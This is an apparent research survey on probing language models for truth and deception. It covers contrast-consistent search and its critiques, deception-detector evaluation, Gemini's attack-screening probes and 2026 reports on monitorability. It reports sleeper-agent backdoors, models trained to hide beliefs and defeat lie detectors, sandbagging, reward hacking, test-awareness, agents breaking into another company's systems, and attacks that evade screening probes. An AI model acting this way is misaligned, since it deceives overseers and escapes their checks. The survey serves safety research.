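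Citations show more directly whether mechanistic research took up probing from linguistic work, and the Othello-GPT paper is the clearest link between the two. Li and colleagues cite Tenney, Hewitt and Manning, and Belinkov for their probes, but none of the circuits papers. One member of Li's team had funding from the FTX Future Fund and from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for much mechanistic research. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the mechanistic community, then led the study that found the linear "mine" and "yours" directions. In this case, linguistic probing clearly did pass into mechanistic research.

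### A camera that someone has tampered with

Another route into safety research started from a thought experiment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show if a given plan were carried out. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best.

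Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might involve tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The video would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the tampering somewhere. The problem is how to extract this information from the predictor.

An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is in effect a probe. People train it on simple cases, for which they supply the correct answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

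Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every position in the room, the translator looks for the position with the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every case that people can judge correctly, so they have the same training loss. When the camera has been fooled, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people sometimes mislabel the simple cases, the human simulator fits the labels better.

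The usual checks on probes don't help much here. A control task detects memorised labels, but a human simulator can handle new cases without memorising anything. Testing on held-out examples doesn't help either, because nobody can label the cases that matter.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and reject any method if they can think of a plausible situation where it would fail. They therefore treat the human simulator as a possibility to rule out, without predicting that training usually produces one.

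They also limit the problem to facts about the outside world and leave aside what the AI is "trying" to do. They reason that people who knew about the tampering could reject the plan without understanding the AI's motives. So even a complete solution wouldn't necessarily reveal a model's goals.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. They cite *Eliciting latent knowledge* but none of the linguistic probing studies, although one of them, Dan Klein, is well known for his work on parsing. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

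1. Write out a question with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and take the vector for the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the final word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the two vectors into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each text is true.

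Training minimises, averaged over all the questions,

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term on the right pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The table shows the loss for some possible outputs on the question about cats.

| What the probe's output implies | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
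|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| No opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both answers are true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Cats are not mammals | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't identify which group means "yes", because swapping the two answers leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a score can't fall below 50%. They suggest that a model's handling of "and" could identify the groups without labels. If two statements are in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one.

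*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of the test material. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

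More than half of the four-point gain came from one model, T5, where CCS led by 12.7 points. On RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the model's own answers. A simpler method, which takes the direction along which the paired vectors differ most, scored 70.1%, so the consistency term may contribute little.

The experiment closest to the safety premise placed absurd questions and answers before the real question, including the claim that the moon hosted the 1992 Olympics. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to encode correct answers that it did not output. The strange text may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods, since Burns and colleagues found similar effects when the added answers were correct. Most of the other models were hardly affected.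 The study did not test a model that was actively lying, because Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable test.

### What else is consistent?

Two critiques that followed in 2023 both credit the idea of probes to Alain and Bengio's work on image networks. This branch of safety research therefore developed less from linguistic probing than from a source they share.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied CCS to a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights, using plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction step should have prevented. These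 pairs differ from the question-and-answer texts that Burns and colleagues used, so the result is stronger evidence that CCS is fragile than that the original scores were wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency can't single out truth. For any statement x,

P(x is true and widely believed) + P(x is false or not widely believed) = 1.

A probe for "true and widely believed" therefore passes the same test as a probe for "true". Safety researchers most need to distinguish the two when a model has learned something that people don't know.

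They also argue that an accurate probe may extract a judgement that the model itself never uses. Suppose someone's uncle is always wrong about share prices. That person could forecast prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts wouldn't be the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that a probe can reach the minimum loss of zero by tracking any yes-no feature h of a question, however irrelevant. Such a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. If h is 1, the loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0. If h is 0, it is (0 − (1 − 1))² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express all these features, or that training would find them.

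"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that CCS can learn a distinction unrelated to the one it is meant to find. In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The probe's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%. In many runs, it instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. Two other methods that don't use labels also picked up the added words.

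A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

Another test avoids this problem. In a few worked examples, Alice classified texts by topic but gave wrong answers for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies that she had not yet classified, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic, so this effect was less general.

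A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answer was still decodable. The difficulty was picking it out from everything else without labels. These results therefore weaken the claim that CCS can find truth much more than the idea that models encode it.

Collin Burns had suggested a possible answer in 2022, before either critique. If a model has only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model probably has many such features, because predicting internet text requires it to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. This reply seems strong, but nobody has counted the features.

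*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by grouping similar vectors and normalising each group separately, to remove prominent distractions. This might deal with "Banana" and "Shed", but it may not separate real knowledge from a character's beliefs, which are just as consistent. Training probes on labelled data doesn't necessarily solve that problem either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing lie-detection probes on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

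### Gaps between encoded and stated knowledge in 2026

Researchers now often report that models encode information that their answers don't reflect. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a model's internal vectors carried signs of an error while the model gave the wrong answer, then looks for a similar gap in how models classify the capabilities a request requires. Such a gap supports the safety premise only if the probe and the model's answer are compared fairly, and several recent studies show how hard that is.

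*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by doctors. A linear probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, but the model identified only 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers. The researchers call this a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

The two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is how often the probe ranks a hazardous case above a harmless one, and the 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model reported. A doctor who ranked every case correctly but reported only the worst half of the hazards would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. There may well be a real gap between the probe and the model's reports, but measuring it requires comparing them at the same rate of false alarms.

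*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a September 2026 study, examines whether finding such knowledge requires looking inside the model. It compared the scores that a model gave to "yes" and "no" just before it answered. Without a probe or any training, the difference between these scores ranked valid cases above invalid ones with a score of 0.887. The information was present in the output scores but was lost when the model chose a single word. This can happen when a model is biased towards one answer. For example, it may always answer "yes", but by a slightly smaller margin in the false cases. Burns and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale, when correcting for such a bias raised the accuracy of the models' answers from 62.8% to 67.2%.

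A probe can also have information that the prompted model doesn't get. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small Llama models could find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, probes scored 0.93 and prompting scored 0.17 to 0.18. But parallel phrases are usually close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between them scored 0.98. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to hide that clue. The probes' score is therefore weak evidence that the models recognise parallel phrases. When the task was to match stories with the same underlying plot, where distance didn't help, probing and prompting both scored about 0.35.

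The gap that matters most for safety is one that a model maintains on purpose. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models trained to hide what they believed, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, lie detectors that used internal vectors or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but all of them did much worse on these 13. A method that used the written reasoning still reached 82% accuracy (averaged over lies and honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

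Training can also teach a model to evade a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds, and a model trained to defeat that method. The networks in the linguistic studies were not trained to hide syntactic structure.

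## Probes for truth and deception as a test of the premise

Contrast-consistent search, a method designed to identify truth without labels, often identified something else. Probes trained on labelled statements have done better with simple facts, but they are much harder to test on deception because researchers rarely know for certain when a model is being deceptive. Google has put probes into its Gemini models for the easier task of detecting harmful requests.

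### True and false statements in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether Llama 2 models represent truth in the same way across different topics. They wrote short statements that nobody would dispute:

- Cities, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and the same statements with "not".
- Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", also with and without "not".
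- Comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and similar statements with "smaller".
- Pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

They first looked for the vectors that affect the model's answer. They asked the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and copied in vectors from a run where the city was Toronto. Copying the vectors over the statement's last word and full stop moved the answer towards "TRUE". They trained their probes on vectors from this position.

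Their simplest probe uses the direction

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average vector of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. If the averages were (1, 2) and (−1, 2), θ would be (2, 0), and the probe would look only at the first number.

Probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as correct or incorrect with over 95% accuracy in the models with 13 and 70 billion weights. Memorised words can't explain this, because the two topics share almost no vocabulary.

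Transfer was less reliable for statements with opposite wording. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" was roughly the reverse of the direction for "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two pointed the same way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like close association instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether the sentence places Paris in France or denies it. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can pick up this cue, and adding the negated sentences to its training improved its accuracy on other topics.

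The truth probes detect more than how likely a text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training a separate probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. This probe distinguished true from false statements well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than guessing on some other sets, especially where the false statements were more likely than the true ones. For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

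### Changing the verdict

Marks and Tegmark then added θ to the vectors of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect as

effect = (D_after − D_before) / (D_target − D_before),

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and D_target is its value for genuine statements of the opposite kind. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels the altered statements as confidently as genuine ones. The table gives results for the Spanish translations, which none of these probes had seen in training.

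| Training data and method | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with and without "not", difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same, contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Number comparisons, difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
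| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Intervening along a direction learned from statements about cities could therefore change whether the model labeled statements about Spanish words as true or false. This is much better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the model uses something common to both topics.

The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the directions they found had very different effects on the 13-billion-parameter model. As with amnesic probing, a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model depends on the direction the probe found.

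The last row is more awkward because, in the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction for likely text was slightly better at making false statements count as true than the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this. Truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the Spanish set, so the experiment can't separate them well. Repeating it on the negated translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of −0.89, would be a better test.

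Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their study also can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all the statements were uncontroversial. Levinstein and Herrmann had raised the same objection to contrast-consistent search.

Word prediction could plausibly produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so recognising an error helps a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced this in a one-layer transformer. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, then learned over a much longer period to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. The researchers also found a matching pattern in pretrained language models. A feature learned this way represents how reliable a text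 is, not whether the model itself is being honest.

### Why deception is harder to label than a noun

To label a model's answer as deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believed and was trying to achieve, which is what a detector is supposed to reveal. A linguist, by contrast, can label "car" as a noun just by reading the sentence.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, meaning systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. This definition includes bluffing in poker but not a stick insect's camouflage, even though it fools predators.

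Many cases fall between these two. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It may understand that its owner will be misled, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no goal about what Alice believes. To tell a habit from a strategy, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as a strategy would.

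Role-play causes a second difficulty. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is one of several that used a scenario about insider trading. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Because the model has been told to play a character, a denial that looks like a clear lie may be part of the role, just as an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience. A probe that catches these denials may have learned to recognise deceptive characters, which could be useful but wouldn't show that the probe can catch a model deceiving its developers.

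Smith and colleagues found signs that models treat some tests as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions such as "I snap to attention". When the researchers asked it who would write such a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher. Those answers are only suggestive, because the question may have hinted that the prompt was artificial.

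A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to answer differently. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini nearly always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini's internal state has changed along with its answer, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a deception detector should not flag it.

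One response is to take labels from a model's written reasoning, as Cooney did for 13 models trained to hide their beliefs. Smith and colleagues think this works for current models, with the serious limitation that any deception the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest". A probe trained on such data might also detect only the language of scheming.

A well-known success is similarly hard to interpret. "Sleeper agents" are models trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gives 2024, which is the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey of interpretability for safety, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from a few pairs of texts. In one pair, a person asks, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The detector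 used the difference between the average vectors for the two answers. It ranked triggered cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time, although none of the pairs contained the trigger.

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this result to how different the triggered and normal vectors are, since many directions can separate two groups that are far apart. The direction may therefore have little to do with danger, and the probe may not be a lie detector even though it needs almost no data. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a trained response to a date is strategic deception.

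### Screening requests to Gemini

Harmful requests are easier to label because the harm is mostly in the text, where experts can read it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in the public version of Gemini.

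The standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector for token j, w holds the probe's weights and n is the number of tokens. This works tolerably for short requests. But if someone puts a 100-token attack into a prompt with 900,000 tokens of code, the attack makes up only about 0.01% of the average.

An alternative is to use only the highest-scoring tokens. That catches nearly all the long attacks, but a long harmless prompt also has many more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. Three probes of this type flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the probe Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

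The table compares error rates, in percent. In the last column, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself reads each request and classifies it.

| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short coding requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
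| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks built up over a conversation missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Newly disguised attacks missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

Kramár and colleagues combine such results into a single error score, which is 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Flash. The score counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as missed attacks, so it can be low even when a probe misses many attacks.

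The weighting makes sense because a probe with a high detection rate can still be unusable if it flags even 1% of normal traffic. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are attacks. At its rates for short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms.

The probe's main attraction is its low cost. Gemini has already computed the vectors the probe uses, so running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the request. The probe can also classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model, Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of requests gave a lower error score than either method alone, though the margins of error are wide.

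The failure on long prompts is another case of the transfer problem. Training a probe directly on long prompts largely fixed this failure but made training 22 times as expensive. Attacks spread over several turns remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included some.

These probes work in practice, which supports the idea that models contain readable structure. They provide little evidence about whether that structure reveals anything the model conceals, because another model can find the same harm by reading the request.

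### Is the probe better than the alternatives?

Tenney and colleagues showed in 2019 how much of ELMo's score a simple baseline could explain. Safety probes need a similar comparison, with the model's own output as the baseline.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) made that comparison for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In every model with more than 410 million weights, the model's confidence in its output detected errors about as well as the probe or better. The researchers also tried to correct the answers by changing the model's vectors, but this failed in all seven models, even though the probes could detect errors. The models may contain the information without using it, or the probe may have found a different direction from the one the model uses, as the ordinary linear probe seems to have done in the smaller Llama 2 model.

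The probe still had the advantage of working before the model produced any text, so a system could use it to withhold a doubtful medical answer or look up a source first.

Another comparison is with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. They need no labels, and researchers hope each feature will match a recognisable concept.

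In 2025 Google DeepMind found that simple probes outperformed sparse autoencoders on a safety task. The result counts seriously against sparse autoencoders, for which many researchers had high hopes. But probes have an advantage when labels are available, because they train on the distinction they have to make. Autoencoders should be most useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of December 2025* describes a study of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Sparse autoencoders found features that looked suspicious, but the method couldn't reliably avoid false alarms.

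### Internal checks on new models

Developers have also begun to publish checks of models' internals in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The commentator akulakov's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, gives an example from April 2026. Anthropic used activation verbalisers, language models that describe another model's vectors in words. In about 29% of test sessions, the verbalisers indicated that Claude represented the situation as a test but did not say so.

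The 29% figure should be treated with some caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that verbalisers often reconstruct the text the model was reading and base their descriptions on that reconstruction. If a scenario looks artificial, a verbaliser might describe it as a test whether or not Claude had represented it as one.

Anthropic's second experiment is more convincing because it was an intervention. When its researchers suppressed the representations associated with being tested, Claude became somewhat more deceptive and willing to help with misuse. This suggests that the model uses information about whether it is being tested, and that ordinary tests make it look slightly safer than it is. As in amnesic probing, the effect should be compared with that of equally large changes in unrelated directions.

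Results like this are the closest support so far for the second half of the safety premise, that a model's internal vectors can reveal information that its answers don't. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because such results are difficult to check from outside. Without that access, governments may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

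Companies that sell interpretability tools are making stronger claims. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on a task to earn a reward, and probes that detect it in real time. Such a signal is useful for catching cheating, but showing that the model "knows" it is cheating would require ruling out that the signal reflects simpler cues, such as the presence of an answer key.

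### Assessments at the end of 2026

Internal checks have become more important because the usual alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

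One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down its working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve, though they call their measures imperfect. If they are right, better prediction moves more of a model's reasoning into the vectors that probes examine, but a linear probe may not be able to read it.

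Anthropic has changed its research plans partly for this reason. Its interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's vectors and investigations of why models misbehave (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

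It is less clear whether the tools are ready. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents. Henry also looked at the 91-page report of an outside investigation into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and the word "interpretability" doesn't appear in the report. This shows that the investigators didn't use internal methods, not that those methods would have failed. AISI's own *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

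*Understanding AI from the Inside* says the field often assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, but has largely not tested this. It cites a study in which AI agents that audit other models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading internal vectors. It also warns that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that are hard to inspect.

They advise researchers to use simple probes, report control tasks, and intervene on a model before claiming that it uses the information a probe detects. This advice would have been familiar to linguists in 2019. They consider probes suitable for early detection and for choosing which cases to examine more closely, but not for judging whether a model is safe or aligned. The arrangement tested on Gemini is consistent with this view, since it uses a probe that takes little compute to pass doubtful requests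 to a stronger model.
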